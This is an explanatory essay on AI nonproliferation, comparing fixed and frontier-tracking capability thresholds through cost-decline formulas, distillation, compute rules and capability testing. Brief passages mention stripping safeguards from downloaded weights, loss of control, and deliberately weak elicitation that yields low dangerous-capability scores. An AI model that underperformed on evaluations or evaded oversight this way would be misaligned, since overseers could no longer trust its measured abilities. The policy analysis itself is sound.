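# Fixed and frontier-tracking capability thresholds in AI nonproliferation

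## What are fixed and frontier-tracking thresholds?

AI nonproliferation is policy that tries to stop dangerous AI from spreading to more actors, whether states, companies, criminal groups or individuals. The word comes from arms control, where it means limiting who can build nuclear weapons. Any such policy has to set a limit. A fixed threshold sets it at one level of capability, which stays the same as the technology advances. A frontier-tracking threshold sets it relative to the best current systems, so it rises as they improve. The choice matters because models that anyone can download trail the leading ones by months. Governments using different thresholds may therefore disagree about whether nonproliferation succeeded in a given year.

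### Weights, compute and the frontier

An AI model consists largely of its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training until the model gives useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options, from models that no outsider can use to releases that include weights, training data and code with no restriction on use.

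Only models at the far end of that range are properly called "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers publish the weights but withhold the data or the full code. The missing parts matter little for nonproliferation, since the weights are what a person needs to repurpose the model. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, and others run on a personal device.

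Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, while the finished model runs on a cluster of only a few. A government that wants to know who is training such models can look for the few very large data centres, but it has no comparable way to find everyone who is running such a model.

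The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given time. It moves as more capable models appear, so a model at the frontier in spring can be unremarkable by winter without having changed.

### Toner's two targets

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, draws the distinction most clearly in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep catastrophically misusable AI away from malicious actors. Toner separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A policy with a frontier target covers the largest and most compute-hungry systems, whatever they can do at the time. A policy with a fixed-capability target has to cover any system with a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage.

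She objects to fixed targets because they get cheaper to reach. The cost of building the best model in the world keeps rising, but once somebody has reached a given level of capability, the cost of reaching it again drops fast. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she gave the examples of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and the language model GPT-3, which were difficult to build at the time but are now easy to recreate.

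Toner shows what this does to a control regime by imagining a history of the atomic bomb in which a small weapon needs less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. At first, inspectors can manage by tracking large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Some years later, anyone who owns a big enough plot of land is a suspect, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime becomes more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but Toner writes that in AI, something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop within a couple of years.

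The comparison is, if anything, kind to the AI inspector. Each new bomb-maker in Toner's story still has to gather some uranium and enrich it. Someone who downloads weights skips the making altogether. (In another respect it is too harsh, since a model is not itself a weapon, and a would-be poisoner still needs materials and a place to work.)

### Which fear each design answers

Terrorist misuse depends on an absolute level of capability. A group that wants to shut down a hospital's computers needs only a model that is good enough to do it, and that model remains good enough when a better one appears. A fixed threshold is meant to address this risk by permanently keeping the dangerous ability from people outside a trusted circle.

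Some people argue that the threshold for misuse should also track the frontier, because defenders with the newest models can beat attackers with older ones, for example by using one generation's medical knowledge to make vaccines against viruses that the previous generation helped design. Toner grants that this can work to some extent in some cases. But she treats it as one part of using an "adaptation buffer", the time society has to prepare for a dangerous ability before it becomes widely available, and not as a reason to make nonproliferation the main goal. That seems right, because a better model helps defenders only if it is already in use in places such as hospitals when an attack comes.

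Rivalry between states raises a different worry. A government that fears a rival cares about the gap between their capabilities, and an ability both already have doesn't change that gap. Controls on a scarce input look more sensible here. Toner calls export controls on chips useless for stopping somebody from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing the number of players who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Similarly, she doubts that control features built into the chips would stop terrorists, but thinks that with much more technical work they might help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

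Another concern is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. People who fear this are mostly worried about the most advanced systems, and some of them want only a few developers at the frontier. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Toner described their reasoning that two leading developers can coordinate more easily than ten and are easier for an outside body to regulate. A frontier-tracking threshold is meant to keep the number of leading developers small. The drawback, Toner added, is that very powerful technology in the hands of a small group has historically turned out badly for everyone else.

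However, part of the fear of losing control also applies to a fixed level of capability. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm itself, if it can substantially help to build another model that would, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model that can speed up AI research in this way remains a hazard after the leading models have passed it. A regime that monitors only the most capable models would miss the point at which models with that level of capability became available to the public.

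Public debate often blurs this distinction. Toner reports that many advocates of nonproliferation talk about terrorists and hackers, but when questioned turn out to be at least as worried about AI takeover, and to expect progress so fast that the controls need to last only a short time. She can largely accept the measures they have in mind, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. She rejects a promise to keep a fixed ability out of bad hands indefinitely.

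### One capability, from January to July

Suppose that capability X is the ability to guide a novice through an attack on a power grid. In January, a closed model becomes the first with X. Its developer trains it to refuse requests for this help, filters its outputs and watches for suspicious accounts. In July, after a delay of six months, another developer publishes the weights of a model that also has X.

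A fixed regime with its threshold at X has failed in July. It undertook to keep X out of general circulation, and X is now in general circulation. (A stricter kind of fixed regime would allow nobody to reach X, the first developer included, and that one failed in January. Barnett favours strictness of this sort, on the ground that containing a dangerous model after training means monitoring even the small clusters that could run it.)

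Now suppose a government uses a frontier-tracking threshold. By July the closed developers have moved on to a more powerful capability, Y, which no open-weight model has. The same few companies still have the most advanced systems, and their lead is as large as it was in January. The regime has succeeded by its own standard, because it set out to limit who has the most advanced systems. But the novice with a grudge against the power company can do X in July under either regime.

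Something similar happened with general reasoning ability, though this is not in itself a dangerous capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 three months after OpenAI's closed model o1, and observers said the gap between the United States and China had nearly vanished. By September 2025 OpenAI had moved on to stronger models, and Toner put the gap at about nine months, perhaps more. The American lead had recovered by a frontier-tracking measure, but R1 was still available to download.

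DeepSeek has tried to use both kinds of threshold at once. On December 3, 2026, it posted a policy on when it would withhold model weights. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), the policy ranks each new model in four areas of risk: cyberattack, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model that falls below the strongest existing open-weight model needs only routine evaluation before release. One that matches or beats the open-weight leader but trails the frontier also needs an analysis against "red lines", which describe unacceptable outcomes and do not depend on rank. DeepSeek would publish the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier only if that analysis showed an adequate margin of safety. The policy was gone from the company's website by the following day.

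Under these rules, a model with X is at the frontier in January and faces the strictest test. Once the closed leaders have reached Y, it drops to the middle tier. Once open-weight models have moved past X, another model with X needs only the routine evaluation, although X is as useful to an attacker as before. Such a rule is based on what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the amount that a release adds to the existing danger. If everyone can download X, one more copy adds little. They also warn that a series of small additions can add up to a large one.

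### Why nobody can take the weights back

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An order to a developer could not shut off an open-weight model this way.

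According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit how many requests a customer makes, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The new holder can train the model further for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper machines and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge. Özcan and colleagues note that removing safeguards this way costs little, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licence terms are a weak substitute for these controls. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but there were still allegations that they had served Chinese military purposes.

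Websites that host models can take them down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find another copy. The files are not large by industry standards, at about one terabyte for the top open models, according to Barnett. He considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse. He is hardly more hopeful about weights shared with only a limited group, because nobody could verify that the group had made no further copies. Theft can have much the same effect as publication, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weights being stolen as of December 2025.

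A developer can control an open release only before it happens, a point that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes in urging more care at that stage. A fixed regime must therefore prevent every release of X, by every developer in every country, and a single failure is permanent, whereas a frontier-tracking regime can lose ground one year and regain it the next. But this permanence is also the best argument for a fixed limit, since a mistake that nobody can correct is worth a great deal of effort to avoid. A fixed limit would also give up real benefits, because open weights allow private use on one's own machines, independent auditing, and adaptation to languages that the large companies neglect.

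The six months in the example are plausible. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. How long is the delay for the abilities governments fear most, and which of the two designs is still worth having if the delay is that short?

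## Why does a given AI capability get cheaper to reach over time?

Toner's case against fixed targets rests on the claim that repeating an AI achievement costs far less than making it the first time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) collects these examples and builds a simple model to explain them.

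### From money to performance

The model has two steps. A developer invests i dollars, and the hardware of the day turns the money into a compute budget of b operations, so b = f_h(i). The algorithms of the day then turn those operations into performance, so p = f_a(b). Put together:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the AI model can do in the world, such as solve coding problems. Performance tends to rise smoothly with compute, but a capability can appear abruptly once performance passes some level. The explanatory model also depends on the assumption that the developer has enough training data.

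A given AI capability gets cheaper to reach because both hardware and algorithms improve. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Algorithms improved faster, at least in image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The same investment therefore yields higher performance each year, whoever makes it.

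On a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, progress moves the whole curve up and to the left. The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and the performance that a given investment buys rises, which they call the performance effect. Both effects come from the same shift, so the performance effect can't occur without the access effect. A fixed threshold is a horizontal line on this graph, and the budget needed to reach it shrinks each year.

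Pilz and colleagues describe how a capability X spreads among three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as a big company adding AI to its products, can afford substantial training but don't try to lead. Individuals and academics have very little compute. At first, nobody can afford to train a model with X. After one round of improvements, the large investors can, while everyone else has better models that still fall short. After another round, the secondary actors can too. Eventually an individual can train a model with X, but by then the large investors' models are far more capable.

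In this account, the leading developers see most new dangers first, which can give governments warning. Specialised models are an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. A biological tool of that size could be dangerous even if no large developer had encountered the danger first.

### What stretches the lead and what shrinks it

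This simple version keeps every budget constant and shares every improvement equally. In practice, the leaders' budgets grow much faster than other people's. *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from the AI research institute Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

That spending raises the frontier. A leader that doubles its budget reaches X sooner, which lengthens its head start. But this does not change the date on which a small laboratory can afford to train X, because that date depends on the laboratory's own budget and on the state of hardware and algorithms.

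Private methods hold followers back. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. The secrecy has since deepened. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, was published without most of its most informative evidence because Anthropic had removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A follower without these methods has to use older, less efficient ones, so it pays more to reach the same capability.

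A performance ceiling instead narrows the leaders' advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and even the best-funded laboratory can hardly improve on that. Once the leaders are near a ceiling, the performance effect gives them almost nothing, while the access effect continues to bring others up to their level. A ceiling can also be practical, where performance still rises but no longer helps with the task, as may happen with an attack on a power grid.

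### How long does a follower wait?

Suppose the first developer spends C on reaching X, and the cost of reaching X then falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it is C/g^t. A follower with budget B can afford X when C/g^t has come down to B, which gives:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

Suppose a capability first costs $1 billion to reach, and that cost falls by a factor of g = 6 each year. For a follower with $1 million to reach it, the cost has to fall a thousandfold, which takes t = ln 1000 / ln 6 = 6.91/1.79, or about 3.9 years.

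In this formula, the wait depends on budget and cost only through their logarithms. A hobbyist with $1,000 has a thousandth of the follower's budget but waits only twice as long, 7.7 years. For the same reason, errors in C have a limited effect, but they still matter. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. If the true cost of X is a tenth of what a government believes, the follower reaches X 1.3 years earlier than the government expects.

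If a follower's $1 million budget also doubles each year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 12 a year instead of 6, and the wait drops to 2.8 years.

### How fast does the cost fall?

The 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Better algorithms and extra compute are hard to separate because the two have grown together, so they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the models were trained the same way and only the compute differs. Capability rose by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the leading models, capability at a given level of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a fall of about sixfold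 a year in the compute needed for a given capability.

The same data also provide an estimate of the performance effect. With compute held constant, better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, while the frontier as a whole was rising by 0.55. Kaplan goes further, saying that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities.

The sixfold estimate is uncertain. It ranges from no fall at all to a fiftyfold fall, depending on which Llama generation is used for the comparison. Looking only at the models with the most efficient algorithms, instead of the most capable ones, gives a ninefold fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three lower estimates, of roughly three or four times a year.

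Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a higher best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It tries to count post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions, which the older estimates mostly miss. It also gives a reason to doubt any single value of g, because some improvements save proportionally more compute at larger scales. Replacing an older language model design with the modern one, the Transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in small experiments and 26 in experiments thirty times larger. A follower with little compute may therefore gain less from the same advances than a developer with a lot, and wait longer than the formula implies.

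*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measured catching up more directly. It found the smallest amount of compute yet used to reach each level of capability and tracked how that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was nearly sixtyfold. Scher's overall guess for the year ahead was twentyfold, with a range from 2 to 200. One critic replied that the detailed results ranged from barely above 1 to more than 19,000, that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. The critic disagreed more with the method than with the number, since the critic's own forecast for one test case implied a fall of about thirteenfold in a year.

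| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Source of the figure | Wait if the follower has 1/1,000 of the first cost | Wait if the follower has 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 10.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 3.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 20 | Scher, overall guess | 2.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.8 years | 0.6 years |

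These values of g are based on operations and exclude the falling price of chips. If the amount of computing a dollar buys still doubles every two years, g is multiplied by about 1.4, and the 3.9 years fall to 3.2.

The estimates also differ in whether they include models trained by distillation, meaning on the outputs of a stronger model. Ho and colleagues excluded these models, so their estimate of six is closer to the rate for a follower who repeats all the work. Scher included them, so his estimate of 20 reflects some of the benefit of copying.

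### Copying instead of repeating

Distillation starts with access to a stronger model, often through the same paid service that ordinary customers use. The follower sends that model a great many questions and keeps the answers, preferably with the reasoning steps, then trains its own model to produce similar text. The follower avoids much of the cost of discovering how to solve the problems because the stronger model supplies worked solutions.

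Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a capability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the language model BERT's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reviews more recent cases and cautiously concludes that distillation can cut the compute for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and for a narrow skill by much more. Distillation doesn't require much text either. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) were enough to pass on a good part of what DeepSeek's R1 could do, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

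How much ability a smaller copy loses depends on the subject. R1 scored 97.3% on a test of competition mathematics and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A copy with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with the 37 billion that R1 uses at a time, scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. If dangerous skills can be copied as well as mathematics, small models will have them early. Skills that need wide factual knowledge, as many in biology do, should be harder to fit into a small model. Closed models also refuse many dangerous questions, so a developer copying one may have to copy its general ability and hope the dangerous skills come with it.

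Even for a well-funded laboratory, distillation brings a follower's model towards the teacher's level but does little to take it further. Strong reasoning usually also requires the follower to run its own trial-and-error training. A leader can also prevent distillation of its best model by keeping that model private. Epoch AI doubts that distillation fully makes up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that distillation does not give China equal or better AI but can bring its best models to within a few months of America's. His company has an interest in the matter because it sells access to closed models, but his estimate agrees with Epoch AI's reading.

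DeepSeek's R1 shows how far off the catch-up formula can be. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses, very roughly, that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. With g = 6, the formula predicts that a developer with a tenth of the compute would need fifteen months to catch up, but R1 came out little more than four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. Distillation may explain part of the difference. O1's release also contributed by showing that reasoning models worked, and several laboratories then rebuilt the method from public information.

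Theft or release of a model's weights removes the training cost for whoever obtains them. Pilz and colleagues expect rival companies, states and major terrorist groups to try to steal the weights of highly capable models, and a thief who succeeds has X immediately, whatever C was. When a developer publishes its weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, everyone can use the model without training it. The individual who would have waited 3.9 years with $1 million, or 7.7 years with $1,000, can instead have X as soon as a richer developer releases a model that has it.

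### When a capability becomes open

So for the public at large, the follower who matters is the first developer that both reaches X and publishes the weights. Let T(X) be the date when the first closed model has X, and L(X) the delay until the first open-weight model has it. Then:

X becomes open at T(X) + L(X)

This is true by definition, whatever the estimate of g. The formula shows what does and doesn't affect the date. It doesn't include anything the leaders build after T(X). If they go on to reach Y and Z, or double their lead, X still becomes open on the same day unless their progress changes L(X).

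Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability. If the frontier began to rise twice as fast and the delay stayed at four months, the gap would widen to 16 points. That would improve the position of a government with a frontier-tracking threshold, but a government trying to contain a fixed capability X would have the same amount of time as before, and faster progress would bring the next dangerous capability sooner.

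Four months is also much shorter than the catch-up formula gives for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute. With g between 6 and 10, a developer catches up in four months only if it is about twofold behind, so copying would have to cut a tenfold disadvantage to a twofold one. This fivefold reduction roughly matches the several-fold help that Epoch AI credits to distillation, but the match may be partly luck because the tenfold figure describes whole companies' spending, not single training runs.

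The delay L varies by capability and by how one tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds a delay of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. L also does not apply to everyone, since a state that steals the weights has X before T(X) + L(X), and a person without the hardware to run a large model has it later.

### The cost of running it

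Hardware is the last thing that could keep an individual from obtaining X, but only briefly. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on one top gaming chip, costing under $2,500, matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. By July 2025, a model from the Korean company LG that can run on such a chip scored 74%. Epoch AI warns that small models are more often tuned to the tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

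Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the top score on a widely used index rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. Part of this gain came from compression, which stores each weight less precisely so that a bigger model fits. The largest open models may take longer to match on small hardware. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicts that a model running on a single gaming chip will match GLM 5.2 in roughly 18 months, though this is one speaker's forecast at an industry conference.

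People who rent computing by the hour also benefit. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed about a factor of 3 a year to better algorithms. Even this decline may not matter to a serious attacker. Someone planning a single catastrophic attack has only one task to run, so they can rent a server the week the weights are released instead of waiting for the price to fall or for the model to fit on a laptop.

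## What can a threshold measure?

A government that writes "capability X" into a rule must also say how to establish that a model has it. It could count the computing used in training, compare the model with the largest training run so far, or test the model directly. Since November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been debating pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developer teaches it anything else. The choice of measure partly determines whether the threshold stays fixed or moves, whatever the government intended.

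### Training compute

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). A January 2025 US rule on exporting model weights used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same figure, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 notes in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The EU, California and New York laws impose safety duties and don't try to restrict who can obtain models, but a nonproliferation rule that used compute would face the same difficulties.

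The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can apply before a model exists. A developer has to reserve chips for a training run, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take before it starts. Compute also tends to rise with capability, and Kumar and Manning accept it as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

Outsiders, however, have to guess how much compute went into training a model. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30, 2026 that a 10^25 FLOP threshold would burden smaller developers, and put leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Four days later Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26, including some that had advanced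 the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this figure covers later training as well as pretraining. One reply there noted that Anthropic's largest models could still be above 10^26, so Sacks and Kaplan may both be right.

A developer can also move work to where the rule doesn't count it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that governments wrote their rules on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs produce more capable models, while companies were turning to models that reason for longer when someone uses them. A limit on training compute doesn't count the compute used for that reasoning. A developer can instead relabel work so that the rule doesn't cover it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define which uses of compute improve AI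 capabilities. They expect companies to relabel their activities in this way, so they would rather count too much than too little.

### How an ability slips below the line

Suppose capability X first takes 10^26 FLOP to reach, ten times the EU's threshold. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues, X takes 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Developers could train a model with X below the threshold after about fifteen months, without breaking any rule. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, this would take about 25 months.

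Something like this has probably happened already. If Epoch AI's rough estimates are right, OpenAI's o1 was trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and DeepSeek's R1 reached comparable reasoning ability within months using about 4 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The estimate for o1 is close to a guess, but R1 would reach the threshold only if its actual compute were at least 2.5 times the estimate.

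The best model a developer can train just under a fixed compute threshold gets better every year as algorithms improve, so the threshold does not fix a capability. The threshold doesn't track the frontier either, because the leading developers can also add compute. To keep the permitted capability constant, a government would have to divide the threshold by about six every year. After five years, a threshold that began at 10^26 would be near 10^22.

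Anthropic now makes a version of this argument. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss some capable models, and that the company has urged 10^25 since June. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than competitors. But at the sixfold rate, a single cut to 10^25 would be offset in about fifteen months. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26.

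### How many models would a rule cover?

A regulator's workload, however, gives it a reason to raise the threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected that the total computing power available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that training released models would take 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

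Then they divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the total. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate, the division among sizes and the largest model's share.

The forecast is for 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (median 165), and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81). Both ranges are 90% intervals. The public estimates used for the forecast showed about 30 models above 10^25 and 2 above 10^26 in April 2025.

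Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, the median forecast is 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028, with an interval of 6 to 35. Part of the contrast with the fixed thresholds arises because their totals are cumulative, while these are yearly counts. But yearly counts also rise under a fixed threshold. Based on the medians, about 22 new models would exceed 10^25 in 2025 and about 48 in 2028.

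The forecast has several weaknesses. Every observed count for 2020 to 2023 fell inside Kumar and Manning's intervals, but they had fitted their forecasting model to those same years. Their database lists only notable AI models, which makes the counts too low. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the count for the 10^26 threshold is too high, since outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used to train Claude. Some models above the EU's threshold also fall outside EU law, such as those available only in China.

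Even so, the trend means that a regulator with a fixed compute threshold would have to lower it each year to keep it at the same level of capability. To keep its workload constant, the regulator would instead have to raise the threshold, because the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. The EU's AI Office has the power to raise or lower its threshold.

### Distance from the largest run

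Under a frontier-tracking compute rule, the regulator could identify the model trained with the most compute every three months. Anyone who then trains a model with at least a tenth as much compute has to report it. This keeps the number of cases manageable. Whether it covers the right ones depends, as Kumar and Manning say, on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the amount relative to the frontier.

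The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which its developer usually keeps secret. If that run took 10^27 FLOP, as Sacks's figure implies, the reporting line is 10^26 and most of the Claude models from 2026 fall below it. If it took 10^26, the line is 10^25 and many more models are covered. One developer's enormous, wasteful run also raises the line for all its competitors.

Ranking models by capability, as DeepSeek did in its short-lived policy on open releases, would avoid rewarding waste. But someone has to decide whether unreleased models count. On Anthropic's in-house version of a general capability index, its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 in November 2026, and an unreleased model scored 186.3. A developer that compares itself only with public models will think it is closer to the frontier than it is. Under a rule on releasing weights, that mistake would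 at least make the developer more cautious.

### Testing for the ability itself

The leading companies' safety frameworks, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, rely on tests of what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators can ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much more often those with the model succeed. Developers then consider the results when making decisions about developing or deploying the model.

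Such a threshold is fixed, in that a better model elsewhere doesn't change what counts as dangerous. Crossing it calls for safeguards, but the model may keep the dangerous capability. This works much better for closed models than for open-weight ones, whose safeguards any user can remove.

The threshold can also drift without anyone rewriting it. Suppose the novices without the new model may use anything publicly available, including last year's open-weight models. As those models improve, the comparison group does better and the new model's measured contribution shrinks, even if it gives as much help as before. To keep the threshold fixed, the test needs to give the comparison group the same resources each time, such as textbooks and a search engine.

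Two competent evaluators can place the same model on different sides of a threshold because scores depend on elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model with good prompts, tools and surrounding software. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on three tests, one of them in cybersecurity.

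Suppose a model crosses a threshold when it solves half of a set of hacking tasks. One evaluator uses a plain prompt and a single attempt, and the model solves 40%. Another builds custom tools and allows ten attempts, and the model solves 60%. Both measurements are valid, but the second is a better guide to what the model could do for a determined attacker, who may keep improving the tools for years after downloading the weights.

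Results also depend on the evaluator's access to the model. An evaluator who can't switch off a model's safeguards may mistake a refusal for inability. When Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's, it tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Capability tests can only be run once a model exists. They also stop distinguishing between the best models as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A test near its ceiling can still show that a model has passed a fixed threshold, but it can't rank the leading models.

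Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks on one scale, though a scale of general ability gives little information about smallpox-related ability in particular. Harder tests can also be difficult to build. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

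A developer that wants a low score can get one by doing a poor job of eliciting its model's capabilities. Kaplan argues that a general index discourages this, because the company would have to make its product worse or lie to auditors. The argument seems weaker for dangerous biology skills, because few paying customers would miss them.

### Pretraining loss

In pretraining, a model reads a vast amount of text and learns to predict each next token. Its loss on a piece of text it hasn't seen is

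loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came in position i. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and perfect prediction would give zero. (Perplexity, the other common name for this measure, is e raised to the power of the loss.) After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining loss doesn't register that stage.

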